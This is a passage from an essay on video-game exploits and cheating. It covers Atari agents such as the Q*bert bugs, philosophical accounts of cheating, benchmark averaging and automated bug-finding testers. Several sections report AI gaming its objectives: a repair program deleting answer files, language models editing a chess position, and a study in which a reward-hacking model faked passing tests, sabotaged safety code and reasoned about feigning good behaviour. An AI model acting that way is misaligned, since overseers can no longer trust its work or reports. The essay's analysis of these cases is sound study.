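Sticky actions would fail the test, because a real console doesn't randomly repeat the player's last action. They make the environment a better measure of general ability but a less faithful copy of the console, so an exploit that needs exact timing might work on a cartridge and fail in the researchers' environment. Machado and colleagues cite Q*bert as a game with bugs that an agent can exploit through a perfectly timed sequence, and credit a personal communication from Ziyu Wang. Their paper appeared in September 2017, five months before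 the preprint about the blinking pyramid. It doesn't describe the bug, which may be different from the one in the preprint, but at least one researcher already knew that Q*bert had a bug of this kind.

The computer game NERO needs a modified test because it has no cartridge and players don't control its robots directly. Players train teams of simulated robots, which evolve as the game runs, and can build walls to teach the robots to go around obstacles. According to Lehman and colleagues, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that let them walk straight up the walls. The cause was a little-known bug in Torque, the commercial software on which the developers had built the game. The developers fixed it before releasing the polished version in 2005.

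The nearest equivalent of the original console is the released version of NERO, in which the wiggle no longer worked. In the development version, the robots really did get over the walls, because the walls didn't represent anything outside the game. If someone had used NERO to design real robots, the wiggle would have been as useless as Feldt's controllers.

| Case | What it depends on | Would it work on the original console? |
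| --- | --- | --- |
| Q*bert, blinking pyramid | A bug in the ROM | Yes for the bug; unknown for a score near a million |
| Q*bert, luring Coily over the edge | A bug in the ROM | Yes, at least in the version players already knew |
| Tetris, endless pause | The start button | Yes, until someone turns off the console |
| Road Runner, dying to replay level 1 | The rule for lost lives | Almost certainly; no reported trial |
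| Montezuma's Revenge, returning key | Probably a timed rule in the ROM | Probably; no reported trial |
| Million-point rollover | The score counter and the researchers' layer | Probably for the counter; no for the negative reward |
| Endless BattleZone and Yar's Revenge | Unknown | Unknown |
| Memorised action sequences | An identical start and exact timing | Possible in principle; unknown in practice |
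| Sticky actions | The researchers' layer | No |
| NERO, walking up walls | A bug in the Torque engine | No console version; fixed before the 2005 release |

The million in the first row is uncertain because a console player may not be able to keep the blinking round going as long as the agent did. According to the Atari Compendium, a red Coily ends the round.

None of the cases in the table is a confirmed emulator flaw. The endless games are the best candidates. Someone with a BattleZone cartridge could help check by playing until they lose their last life, though a few normal endings would not rule out a rare bug.

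### Acting on the machine

The console test assumes that an agent can act only through the game's controls, but even ordinary moves can sometimes affect the machine instead of the game. In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. Lehman and colleagues report that one program evolved to make a move extremely far from the others. When its opponents tried to expand their stored boards to include the new square, they ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

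Other programs have bypassed the task more directly. GenProg evolves repairs for faulty software, and in one experiment it scored candidates by how closely their output matched the correct answers stored in a set of files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every candidate perfect marks, although they were all still broken. No sequence of button presses on a console corresponds to deleting those files, so the console test can't be applied. In 2025, some language models that researchers had told to beat a strong chess program likewise altered the stored position of the pieces instead of winning by legal moves.

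## Whether an exploit is cheating: code, intentions and agreements

The blinking pyramid in Q*bert works on an original console, so the machine really awards the points. Whether a player who collects them has cheated depends on what cheating is. Getting the points doesn't rule it out, since a runner who takes a short cut also crosses the finish line.

Most philosophers who write about games start from the definition in Bernard Suits's *The Grasshopper* (1978). For Suits, playing a game means pursuing a goal under rules that forbid more efficient means, and accepting those rules just because they make the game possible. He called this acceptance the lusory attitude, from the Latin for play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport* (2020) explains the definition with golf. The easiest way to get the ball into the hole would be to drop it in by hand, but golfers accept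 a rule against this because the game couldn't exist without it.

Suits also described three kinds of people who spoil games for others. The Marginalian (2026) sorts them by whether they recognise the game's rules and its goals:

| | Recognises the rules | Does not recognise the rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognises the goals | Player | Cheat |
| Does not recognise the goals | Trifler | Spoilsport |

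The Q*bert agent that kept luring Coily off the pyramid is hard to place in this table. If the goal is to colour the cubes, the agent ignored it and looks more like a trifler than a cheat. If the goal is to score points, the agent pursued it very well and cheated only if the Coily trick broke a rule.

Suits thought that a cheat can't win a game, because winning requires playing and playing requires following the rules. Philosophers call this the logical incompatibility thesis. Taken strictly, it implies that a 100-metre race ends for good at the first false start. MacRae (2024), in *Why the rules do not prohibit cheating in sports*, argues that the thesis doesn't apply to sports. The four accounts below disagree about which acts count as cheating, but none of them depends on the thesis.

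### The code as the rulebook

The first account is the most generous to exploits:

1. The rules of a game determine which moves are legal.
2. The rules of a video game are its code.
3. Any move that the code carries out is therefore legal, and making it is not cheating.

Speedrunners often judge an exploit by whether the game's code allows it. In *The Speedrunning museum of accidents*, Scully-Blaker distinguishes a game's implicit rules, which players assume it has, from its explicit rules, which are the code. Walking through a wall may break an implicit rule, but no speedrun breaks an explicit one. According to Engadget, the media scholar Mia Consalvo found a similar view among a group of ordinary players, whom she calls "code is law" followers. They accept Doom's invulnerability mode because the developers put it there, but they object to hacking the same power into Counter-Strike.

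The second premise is the weak one. The rule against moving a rook diagonally matters because a chess player can break it, whereas a video game player can't make the game do something that its code doesn't do. Hemmingsen (2020), in *Code is Law*, concludes that code is more like a law of nature than a rule. He compares a glitch to the Fosbury Flop, the backward jump that Dick Fosbury brought to the high jump. Fosbury used the laws of physics in a way that nobody had thought of, and he broke no rule of the sport. Physics made his jump possible, but it was legal because the rules of the high jump allowed it.

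Speedrunners have plenty of rules of their own. Hemmingsen sorts the things they forbid into four groups:

- changing the hardware, for instance by tilting the cartridge in its slot to make the game misbehave, or by using a controller that presses a button rapidly on its own
- changing the code
- deceiving the judges, for instance by splicing parts of several runs into one video
- entering cheat codes, the secret inputs that unlock levels or powers

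Cheat codes are the hardest case for the first account. The level-select code in Sonic the Hedgehog is part of the game, and entering it doesn't alter the cartridge. The game's program permits both this code and glitches that carry Sonic from near the start of a level to its end, but speedrunners may use only the glitches.

A defender could reply that runners are free to add rules, and that someone who enters the level-select code breaks the runners' rule and not the game's. This answers the objection but greatly narrows the account, because the only way to cheat at a video game itself would be to tamper with the software, and every other kind of cheating would need a different explanation. The account is still useful for distinguishing an agent that acts only through the controls from a program that accesses the software or files behind them, as the evolved repair program did when it deleted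 the files of correct answers.

### The designers' intention

The second account is closer to what many people feel when they first see the blinking pyramid:

1. A game's designers decide what the game is.
2. Where the code fails to do what they wanted, the real game is still the one they had in mind.
3. A player who gains from such a failure, or from a working rule used against its purpose, is not keeping to the real game.
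4. Gaining an advantage in this way is cheating.

A baseball game from 1887 shows the appeal of this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Reddy Mack of Louisville scored and then got in the way of Brooklyn's catcher so that a teammate could score too. The rules prohibited only base runners from interfering with fielders, and Mack had stopped being a runner when he crossed home plate. The umpire called the teammate out anyway. Following the rulebook to the letter could have let teams turn baseball into a wrestling match. Mack had found an exploit in the written rules, and the umpire closed it by appealing to the point of the game. An umpire for Q*bert might likewise rule that a round with no enemies and no end doesn't test anything the game is about.

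The umpire relied on the purpose of baseball, which may differ from what its inventors intended. Hemmingsen argues that nobody has to play as the designers wished. Authors intend people to read a book's chapters in order, but someone who starts with the last chapter breaks no rule. Speedrunners treat games the same way. If a developer's update removes a useful glitch, a community may require everyone to play the older version.

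The account also misclassifies cheat codes, at least in speedrunning. The programmers of Sonic meant players to be able to skip levels with a code, but presumably not with a glitch. Judged by their intentions, the glitch should be cheating and the code should not, but runners hold the opposite. Hemmingsen's explanation is that speedrunners value skill, value shared knowledge of the game more, and value subverting the programmers' intentions most of all. A cheat code makes the game easier in the way its makers planned, so using one does not subvert their intentions.

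Programmers' intentions can also be hard to discover. Warren Davis, who worked on the arcade version of Q*bert, could not speak for the programmers of the Atari port.

Ricksand answers this last problem in *Twere Well It Were Done Quickly*. A player can go by the intentions that the game itself conveys, without interviewing anyone, as a reader might ask what a hypothetical author could have meant. Ricksand also borrows a distinction from the YouTuber EZScape. A glitch is an unintended mechanic with an unintended result, while an "exploit" is an intended mechanic with an unintended result, which is a narrower sense of the word than the one used so far.

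The blinking pyramid is a glitch in this sense. Dying in Road Runner is an exploit in the narrow sense, and Ricksand describes a similar one in The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time. When the hero, Link, dies, the game returns him to one of several fixed places, so speedrunners kill him on purpose to skip a long walk. They call this deathwarping. The Road Runner agent uses death in a similar way, but to gain points rather than save time.

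Ricksand compares deathwarping with a strategic foul, such as a footballer bringing down an attacker because he would rather concede a free kick than a certain goal. A player who deathwarps expects the game to register the death and accepts the penalty. By contrast, in The Wind Waker, another Zelda game, a player can let Link's health reach zero and grab a healing item before the game registers his death. Ricksand calls this cheating because it escapes detection.

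This test separates two behaviours that otherwise look alike. The Road Runner agent loses a life for each replay, which is the penalty the game sets. The Q*bert agent lures Coily off the pyramid and, if the conference paper is right, never incurs that penalty. Ricksand acknowledges that the comparison with fouls is limited, because a foul breaks a rule of football, while many exploits break no rule in any strict sense. The comparison also stretches the idea of detection, since the game has no judge for a player to fool.

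The designers have a stronger claim where they stated a rule than where they only hoped for a certain kind of play. Nguyen, in *The right way to play a game*, rejects the idea that obeying a game's rules gives too much weight to its author. On his view, the rules specify what the game is, not how to interpret it, so someone who ignores them may be having fun with the same cartridge but isn't playing that game. Console manuals, however, mostly explain the controls, the goal and the points, and forbid very little. The second account is therefore better at identifying play that falls outside the design than at showing that the player did anything wrong.

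### What the players have agreed

On the third account, neither the programmers nor their code can settle the question, because it is up to the people who play:

1. People can compete only if they accept the same restrictions.
2. They write some of these restrictions down and leave others unspoken.
3. Someone who takes part leads the others to expect that he will observe both kinds.
4. Cheating is breaking them to gain an advantage.

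The second premise comes from the philosopher Fred D'Agostino, who argued in 1981 that every game has an ethos, a set of unofficial conventions about how its rules apply in practice. In soccer, players kick the ball out when someone needs medical attention, although no written rule requires it. Amateurs often ignore the offside rule, which professionals could never do. As Hemmingsen explains in *Cheaters Never Prosper?* (2020), an ethos allows for a middle category of conduct, which breaks a formal rule but is still accepted by players as part of the game. Many people would put the strategic foul in this category.

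Speedrunners have turned much of their ethos into written rules. Each game has several categories, and *We Call This Controller Skip* (Cook, Charity and colleagues, 2025) describes how the game's community negotiates them case by case. The default is usually "Any%", in which the runner may reach the end by any means. "100%" usually requires most of the optional objectives as well.

When someone discovers a drastic glitch, speedrunners rarely ban it from every category. In Grand Theft Auto: Vice City, runners learned to make the game jump to the code for its closing credits, and the Any% record fell from about 53 minutes to 12. The runners kept those records and opened another category without the glitch for people who missed the old route. Even "glitchless" usually means that a community has banned only certain glitches. When Hemmingsen wrote, the record for Morrowind, a role-playing game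 with nearly 450 quests, was 4 minutes 56 seconds in the category "No Major Glitches". Ocarina of Time runners voted on which techniques to allow in glitchless runs, and they acknowledge in their rules that a glitch is hard to define.

The same button presses can therefore set a record on one list and lead to disqualification on another. The code and the designers' intentions are the same in both cases. Only the agreement differs, which is good evidence for the third account.

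Tool-assisted runs, which people prepare frame by frame in an emulator, are another example. Cook and colleagues point out that a live run can at best equal a tool-assisted one, since anyone could copy the player's inputs into a new tool-assisted run. Ranking the two together would make little sense, so they have separate categories. A tool-assisted run deceives nobody unless it is presented as a live player's, which would be fraud. Murphy's Nintendo program relied on save states, so it has more in common with tool-assisted runs than with live ones, although tool-assisted runs are made by people and not by search programs.

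Pausing Tetris can also be acceptable in one setting and cheating in another. *Submission #7265* (trapmix21, 2021) presents a tool-assisted run of Nintendo's Tetris that uses the pause button to choose pieces. The judge at TASVideos, the site that received the run, noted that other Tetris runs there had used the trick to great effect, and objected only that the site had already published a more impressive run. In a live match the same pause could be cheating, because it would give one player a choice of pieces, or time to think, that the opponent lacked. Organisers who want to prevent this have to forbid pausing or specify when players may pause.

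The usual objection to this account is that it makes cheating arbitrary. Ricksand observes that the same glitchless run could be a world record or a disqualification depending only on the date. Opinions do change. In *Your glitch discoveries*, a thread on the TASVideos forum, one experienced editor recalls that the community once frowned on resetting the console during a run, or on using a Japanese cartridge to save a second, but later decided that "anything goes". Conventions can also be unjust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a team that never passes the ball to a black player.

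William Morgan, who defends a version of this account, replies that players can criticise such surface conventions by appealing to deeper ones, such as the amateur ideal of playing for the love of the game. His critics ask what would justify the deeper conventions. A simpler reply is that the third account only has to explain who has cheated, not which agreements are good. A country's choice to drive on the left or the right is arbitrary, but a driver who ignores it is still at fault. *Formalism Conventionalized* defends Suits in a related way, by combining his definition with the philosopher David Lewis's theory of conventions that coordinate what people do. A player on the racist team who passes to everyone breaks its convention without taking an unfair advantage of anybody, so the fourth premise doesn't make him a cheat.

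A bigger difficulty is that there may be no agreement to break. *Rule Sets, Cheating, and Magic Circles* (2005) reports that Consalvo had spent four years asking players how they define cheating. *Gaining Advantage* (2005) analyses interviews with 24 players and a survey of 50 more. Looking back on her research, Consalvo (2009) reported that players disagreed about what cheating is and when it is acceptable, whether they played alone or with others. Speedrunners avoid this problem by writing the rules down, but most people who play at home have never discussed what counts as cheating with anyone.

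### Someone to cheat

The fourth account says that cheating always has a victim:

1. Cheating is a wrong that one person does to another.
2. It consists in deceiving the other person or putting them at an unfair disadvantage.
3. Where nobody suffers either of these, nobody has cheated.

In one view that Consalvo describes, cheating means cheating another player and is measured by the social harm it causes (Conway, 2010, *SI 410 Ethics and Information Technology*, lecture slides on Consalvo's work). Someone playing alone could then use any bug or cheat code in good conscience.

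Some players disagree. The Strong National Museum of Play's *the magic circle cheating in video games* mentions purists who consider it cheating to beat a game by anything other than merit, even when playing alone. A defender of the fourth account can treat "cheating yourself" as a figure of speech. Someone who looks up the answer to a puzzle loses the pleasure of solving it, but knows what happened and has deceived no one.

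The word "unfair" causes more trouble. Bluffing in poker deceives the other players, and every good chess move puts the opponent at a disadvantage, but neither is cheating. The account therefore needs a way to tell which deceptions and disadvantages are unfair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual answer is that an advantage is unfair if the players' agreement or the norms they are expected to observe don't permit it. This makes the fourth account depend on the third.

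The third account doesn't depend on the fourth in the same way. Suppose a runner submits a spliced video and a judge rejects it at once. The fake deceives nobody and no other runner loses a place, but most people would say the runner cheated, or at least tried to. The fourth account adds a way to judge how much a breach matters. A hidden splice that takes a record from someone who practised for months is worse than one in a video that no one watches.

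### The video poker bug

An American criminal case tested these ideas. In 2009 John Kane, a Las Vegas gambler, found a bug in a widely used video poker machine called Game King and shared it with a friend, Andre Nestor. After winning a hand at a low stake, a player could go through a particular series of games and menu choices, switch to a higher stake and have the machine pay the old win again at the new rate. For example, a hand worth 800 credits pays $800 at a dollar per credit and $8,000 at ten dollars. The bug worked only if an optional doubling feature was on, so the men got casino staff to turn it on. They each won several hundred thousand dollars.

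Federal prosecutors charged both men with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and with exceeding their authorised access to a computer, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The computer charge was more unusual because neither man had opened a machine or altered its software. In 2012 an appeals court had read that law narrowly in an unrelated case. Prosecutors dropped the computer charge in 2013 and the fraud charge later that year, so no jury decided whether the two had committed a crime.

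The defence relied on something like the first account, arguing that the men pressed only buttons that the machine let any customer press. On the second account they cheated, because nobody designed the machine to pay for the same hand twice at different stakes. The third account depends on what a gambler agrees to by sitting down to play. The men kept to the agreement if it is to accept whatever the machine does, but broke it if it is to accept the advertised payment for each hand at the stake the player chose. The second reading seems more plausible, and gambling machines often carry a notice that a malfunction voids all payments. The fourth account also suggests that the men cheated, since the casinos lost money and did not know why they wanted the doubling feature.

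Hemmingsen argues in *Cheaters Never Prosper?* that a gambler who deceives a casino into handing over the prize can break a formal rule and still be playing the game, provided he accepts the casino's authority to judge whether he followed the rules. The argument covers games of pure chance, such as roulette, when people play them only for the prize, because these games test no skill that cheating could undermine. Video poker is not a game of pure chance, because the player chooses which cards to keep, and Hemmingsen leaves open whether his argument extends to games that mix chance and skill. Even if it does, it would show only that the two men were still playing poker, not that the casinos had to let them keep the money.

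### The accounts applied to the three games

The table treats the agents as if they were people, and leaves aside for the moment whether a program can cheat.

| Case | Against the code? | Against the designers' intention? | Against an agreement? | Is there a victim? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q*bert, blinking pyramid | No | Yes | Only in a contest that bans the bug | Only if someone hides how the score arose |
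| Q*bert, luring Coily over the edge | No | Yes, if the game should have taken a life | Only in a contest that bans the bug | Only if someone hides how the score arose |
| Tetris, endless pause | No | The button, no; pausing forever, probably | Only in a match that limits pausing | Only if an opponent has to wait |
| Road Runner, dying to replay level 1 | No | The rule, no; this use of it, probably | No | No |

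The first column is the same for every case because all the agents acted through the controls. We therefore can't use the first account to distinguish exploiting a programming error from pressing the pause button.

Under the second account, exploiting the Q*bert bugs is cheating, but the other two cases are unclear. Nintendo's designers wanted players to be able to pause, and Atari's wanted the bird to repeat part of the road after losing a life. Neither agent acted against those intentions if they cover only how the game works, but both probably did if they also cover what players use these features for. However, if every unplanned use were cheating, Ocarina of Time players who walk backwards because Link moves faster that way would be cheating too, and few people would say they are.

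The last two columns depend on the context in which the game is played. Researchers who compare Atari scores agree on conditions such as the time limit, the random idle actions at the start, and whether an episode continues after a lost life. None of these conditions forbids exploiting bugs. Chrabaszcz and colleagues therefore broke no agreement when they included the blinking pyramid in their Q*bert results, and they deceived no one, because they described the bug and reported how many test games it affected. Reporting the average score without that explanation would have misled readers about how well the agent played.

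### Whether an agent can cheat at all

The agents in these cases received pictures or memory values and a number to increase. Nobody told them the rules, and they had no way to learn that other players expected anything of them. Suits's definition requires a player to accept the rules because they make the game possible. An agent can't accept a rule it has never encountered, so by this standard it isn't playing Q*bert and can't cheat at it. Similarly, a toddler who slides a rook diagonally makes an illegal move, but most people wouldn't call the child a cheat.

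Penalties don't teach an agent that an act is forbidden. Saunders and colleagues deducted an enormous number of points each time their agent died on the first level of Road Runner. From the reward alone, the agent had no way to distinguish a forbidden act from one that only lost points. People understand that a parking fine, unlike a parking fee of the same amount, implies that the driver did something wrong.

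Whether a result should stand is a separate question from whether the player deserves blame. A tennis ball that lands outside the line loses the point whatever the player knew or wanted, and a contest can likewise strike out a score that came from a banned bug. The first two accounts define cheating as play that departs from the code or the design, so even an ignorant agent can cheat. Objecting to them on that ground confuses the two questions, although most people who use the word "cheat" mean to blame someone.

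The people who run the agent do know the rules. They can enter a program's score in a competition for humans, present a tool-assisted run as a live one, or let readers mistake the use of a bug for skill. They would be cheating in each case, on both the third and the fourth account.

### Models that can read the rules

Language models complicate this answer because people can tell them the rules in words. When a model that is supposed to beat a chess program edits the stored position, it does so despite knowing how chess pieces move. Whether it accepts the rules in Suits's sense is debatable, but it can at least respond to the difference between permitted and forbidden acts.

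Anthropic published experiments on this difference in November 2025, in the paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The researchers studied reward hacking, which means raising a reward without doing the intended task. They first taught a model several ways to cheat on programming exercises, for instance through documents that described them. One trick was to end the program early with a signal that made the tests appear to have passed. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on exercises from Anthropic's own training that were vulnerable to these tricks.

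As expected, the model learned to use the tricks. At about the same point, its behaviour also got worse on tests unrelated to passing exercises, in ways nobody had trained it to behave. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases. In about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to be better behaved than it was.

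In another set of runs, the researchers changed the model's instructions during training, in some cases by a single line. They told the model that exploiting the exercises was acceptable, or even asked it to do so to help them understand the exercises. The model still exploited the exercises in more than 99% of cases, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers call this method inoculation prompting, and Anthropic said it had begun using it to train its Claude models.

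The exercises, tricks and rewards were the same with and without permission, much as the button presses are the same in two speedrun categories. Anthropic compares the effect to the party game Mafia, in which players lie to their friends and nobody thinks worse of them for it. The third account, based on agreements, would describe the difference the same way.

However, the model need not understand agreements as people do to produce this result. The researchers' explanation is that the model had learned to associate cheating on a task with being untrustworthy in general, presumably from text in which the two often appear together. On this account, training it to do what it associated with cheating also strengthened other untrustworthy behavior, and permission weakened the association. The explanation may not matter much for deciding how to train a model. An agent that learns Q*bert from pictures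 and points has no such associations, so permission couldn't change what it learns.

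## Whether an exploit is a good solution: test scores, bug finding and speedrunning

Whether an exploit is a good solution depends on what someone wanted the agent for. An exploit that breaks no agreement can still be useless to the researcher who set the task, and an unwelcome one can be the most valuable thing the agent produced. The blinking pyramid in Q*bert is poor evidence that an agent plays well, but anyone testing the Atari port for bugs would have been glad to find it.

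### How researchers have classified the cases

Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and sorted them into four groups:

- misspecified fitness functions, where the researcher's measure of success doesn't match what the researcher wanted
- unintended debugging, where the search exploits a bug that nobody knew about
- exceeded expectations, where it finds a legitimate solution that goes beyond what the researcher thought possible
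- convergence with biology, where it arrives at something that also exists in nature

Both Q*bert exploits are in the debugging group. They don't meet the paper's definition of a legitimate solution, which must neither subvert the experimenter's intent nor exploit a latent bug. Chrabaszcz and colleagues, who found the blinking pyramid, had called it a novel solution. The two labels are compatible because a solution can be new and still depend on a bug.

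A six-legged robot is a clear case of a legitimate surprise. Its designers wanted it to keep walking with broken legs, so they searched in simulation for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed the robot couldn't walk if none of its feet ever touched the ground, but the search found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

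Other cases are harder to classify. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell two signals apart. It worked only at his laboratory's temperature and relied on manufacturing quirks in that chip, yet Lehman and colleagues list it among the valid solutions. They list a robot arm under debugging, although it found a way to grip a box after researchers had deliberately disabled its gripper. The arm hit the box so that it forced the fingers open, and then held it firmly. Lehman and colleagues seem to have classified these cases by what the experimenter hoped for, not by whether the solution relied on an accident of the hardware. Thompson wanted a circuit that distinguished the signals, whereas the arm's researchers wanted to see what it could do without grasping.

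A thorough check can sometimes show whether an apparent exploit is a good solution. Babak Hodjat's system evolved a solution to a signal-routing problem with what seemed like too few rules to work. The experimenters suspected an exploit, but when they tested the solution on every possible case, it was always right. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the software evaluated them. The experimenters could check it this way because the problem had a finite list of cases with known answers, and no such list exists for playing Q*bert well.

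Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from bad to good. Their bad example is a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over instead. Their good example is move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol. The move surprised expert players and proved pivotal. Both programs did something their designers had not thought of, but AlphaGo's objective, winning the game, was what its designers wanted.

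The authors add that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds apart. The blinking pyramid resembles move 37 if the researcher wanted a high score, or the flipped block if they wanted an agent that colours cubes.

Victoria Krakovna also maintains the public list that made many of these cases famous. In *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the 2018 post that launched it, she calls specification gaming a somewhat vague category and limits it to "behaviors that are clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions".

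Some entries in *Specification Gaming Examples* don't clearly meet that condition. In Elevator Action, an agent stayed on the first floor and killed the first enemy over and over for a small reward. This is suboptimal if exploring the building would earn more, and the deaths in Road Runner are probably suboptimal too. The entry on Montezuma's Revenge attributes the returning key to a flaw in the emulator but says it may be an intentional feature. An ice hockey game fits the condition better. When Murphy's program was about to lose, it used a bug to make an opposing player disappear and forced a draw.

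The list also combines two kinds of fault that need different fixes. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, an agent drove in circles hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. The code that counted the targets worked, so the researchers needed a better reward. In Q*bert, the scoring code was faulty, and fixing the game would be enough. The list is useful for finding cases, but an entry on it doesn't establish whether the behaviour was a bad solution. Its entry on luring Coily over the edge still gives the explanation that Chrabaszcz and colleagues later dropped, that each kill earns an extra life.

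### One exploit in an average

Researchers who test an agent on many Atari games usually want one number for all of them. Because the games score so differently, they first convert each score to a percentage:

100 × (agent's score − random play's score) / (human score − random play's score)

A result of 0% means the agent did no better than pressing buttons at random, and 100% means it matched the human baseline. Researchers take the mean or median over all games.

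Suppose an agent reaches 50% in 57 games and, thanks to an exploit, 8,000% in one more.

- Mean: (57 × 50 + 8,000) / 58 ≈ 187%
- Median: 50%

The mean suggests an agent nearly twice as good as the baseline, although it did half as well in every game but one. The median is much closer to the truth, but it is insensitive to the result in that one game. It would also be 50% if the agent had mastered that game without an exploit or failed at it completely.

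The human score in the formula also matters. Most researchers had used the baseline that DeepMind published with Deep Q-Networks. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde applied the same formula to the human world records and got a median of 4,400% and a mean of 99,300%. Rainbow, then the leading agent, had a median of about 200% and a mean of about 800%, so it was "superhuman" only compared with fairly weak players.

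They therefore propose using the world records as the 100% mark. Records exist for 58 of the 61 games they tested. They also recommend the median as the main figure and a chart that sorts the games into five classes, from "failing" (below 1% of the record) to "superhuman" (above 100%). Measured this way, Rainbow looks very different, and the time limit on each episode has some effect too:

| Time limit per episode | Median | Mean | Games above the human record |
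| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 1 |
| None | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3 |

Removing the limit raises the median by half a percentage point and the mean by almost ten, which suggests that a few games account for most of the change. These gains needn't involve exploits, because in easy games such as Atlantis the agent never dies and its score grows with the time available.

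The researchers want no time limit because people set their records over several hours. In practice, they stop an episode after 100 hours, or after five minutes without a reward. Neither rule would do much to limit the score from an endless exploit, which keeps earning points. The Q*bert agent earned about 960,000 points in 28 minutes. If it kept up that rate for 100 hours, it would earn roughly 200 million.

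To deal with this, they cap scores at 200% of the record when calculating the mean, for games where time and score are unlimited. In the example with 58 games, the cap lowers the mean from 187% to 53%. It limits the effect of these games on the mean without anyone having to decide whether the agent used an exploit or just never died.

Comparing an agent's score with a world record can still be misleading, because some record holders may have used exploits and others may have played under rules that forbade them. If an agent beats a record with a bug the record holder could not use, the two scores are not directly comparable.

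A benchmark could forbid exploits, but someone would have to decide what counts as an exploit in each of 61 games and then watch enough play to enforce the ban. Researchers chose commercial games to avoid writing the tests that their own agents take, and setting these rules would bring that problem back. A ban would also discard evidence of a real ability, since finding a strategy that players have missed for decades is an achievement of some kind.

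If researchers allow exploits without reporting them, readers will mistake the exploits for skill. There seems to be no published estimate of how much of the average Atari score comes from exploits, and producing one would be hard without watching thousands of games. The best policy is probably to keep the score and report how the agent earned it, as Chrabaszcz and colleagues did. A second average that excluded the affected games would also have helped.

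### Looking for bugs

For someone who tests software, an exploit can be the result they want. Robert Feldt learned this when the controllers evolved by his aircraft-braking program exposed a fault in the simulator. According to Lehman and colleagues, the experience led him to theories about using evolution to find bugs, and researchers later recognised this work as an early contribution to search-based software engineering.

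An agent that plays for points is a poor tester because it learns to repeat a bug only if the bug raises its score. If the Atari port of Q*bert had a bug that froze the screen, training would steer the agent away from it, since a frozen game earns no points. The agent also doesn't report the bugs it finds. The researchers learned of the blinking pyramid by watching the agent play.

One remedy is to reward the agent for finding faults. In *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games*, Tufano, Aghajani and colleagues (2022) did this to find places where a game slows down. Their method, RELINE, adds a reward for reaching a slow spot to the reward for playing well. They first tried it on Ms. Pac-Man with four imaginary faults, each of which gave the agent 50 points the first time it passed a certain gate. The RELINE agent found all four in an average of 879 out of 1,000 games,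 compared with 25 for an agent trained only to eat dots.

For a more realistic test, they used SuperTuxKart, an open-source racing game. The agent earned up to 10 points per step for progress along the track, and another 10 whenever the game took more than 18.36 milliseconds to draw four frames. After training, each agent drove 1,000 races:

| Agent | Slow spots found |
| --- | --- |
| RELINE | 173 |
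| Trained only to race | 33 |
| Random actions | 90 |

The random agent's total of 90 is less impressive than it looks, since the agent never got far from the starting line. The slow spots were also mild. The threshold for a slow spot was about 218 frames per second, far faster than a player needs, because the researchers ran the game on powerful hardware with the lowest graphics settings. The experiment shows that changing the reward changes where an agent searches, but it doesn't show that the slow spots would bother players.

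Language models have since made it possible to describe a testing task in words. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing*, built a tester named Titan for online role-playing games, in which many players share a persistent world. They tried it on two unnamed commercial games: a martial arts game for PCs with hundreds of thousands of daily players, and a ten-year-old mobile game.

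Titan works in a loop:

1. It reduces the state of the game to a short description. A character's health, for instance, becomes high, medium or low.
2. It suggests about five actions that make sense in that situation.
3. The language model, GPT-4o, picks an action, and Titan carries it out and records the result.
4. After 20 actions in a row without progress, Titan asks the model what might be wrong, what to try next and whether the cause is likely to be a bug.

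Titan uses separate checks for crashes, tasks that appear impossible to finish, and actions that take much longer than usual. It also records which actions it has tried in which situations, including in earlier runs, and prioritises actions it has tried less often.

The researchers chose ten tasks from each game and ran Titan five times on each task. They compared it with three professional testers who were new to both games and with two automated methods, ReAct and Wuji. ReAct is a general method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and acting, and Wuji is a 2019 tester based on reinforcement learning.

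| | Titan | ReAct | Wuji | Human testers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks completed | 95% | 83% | 82% | 100% |
| Possible situations visited | 73% | 60% | 55% | 34% |
| Known bugs found | 15 | 7 | 9 | 5 |

The human testers finished every task but saw the least of the games, presumably because they went straight for the goal. Some of the bug counts in the last row are uncertain. Wang and colleagues give different figures for the mobile game when they break the bugs down by type, which changes the totals to 10 for ReAct, 7 for Wuji and 3 for the human testers. Titan's total is 15 in both versions, so it leads either way.

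Titan also found four bugs that the researchers describe as previously unknown, and they explain three of them:

- A character could pass through walls and floors into an empty void, because a missing file had kept the game from loading the data that makes surfaces solid.
- A certain item worked from the inventory menu, but using it through a button on the screen froze the game.
- A task that required six kills sometimes counted as complete after five.

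The last two may not have been new. The researchers give very similar examples when they discuss the known bugs, which they took from the developers' records.

Two of these bugs could help a player. Finishing the task after five kills saves a fight, and a hole in a wall may be a shortcut. A speedrunner would welcome both, and an agent rewarded for finishing quickly might learn to use them without anyone noticing. The freeze doesn't help players, so only a testing agent has a reason to look for it.

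Requiring agents to play as the designers intended would defeat the purpose of testing. The other testers followed the expected route, but Titan left it and fell through the wall. Wuji missed the freeze because it always used the inventory menu.

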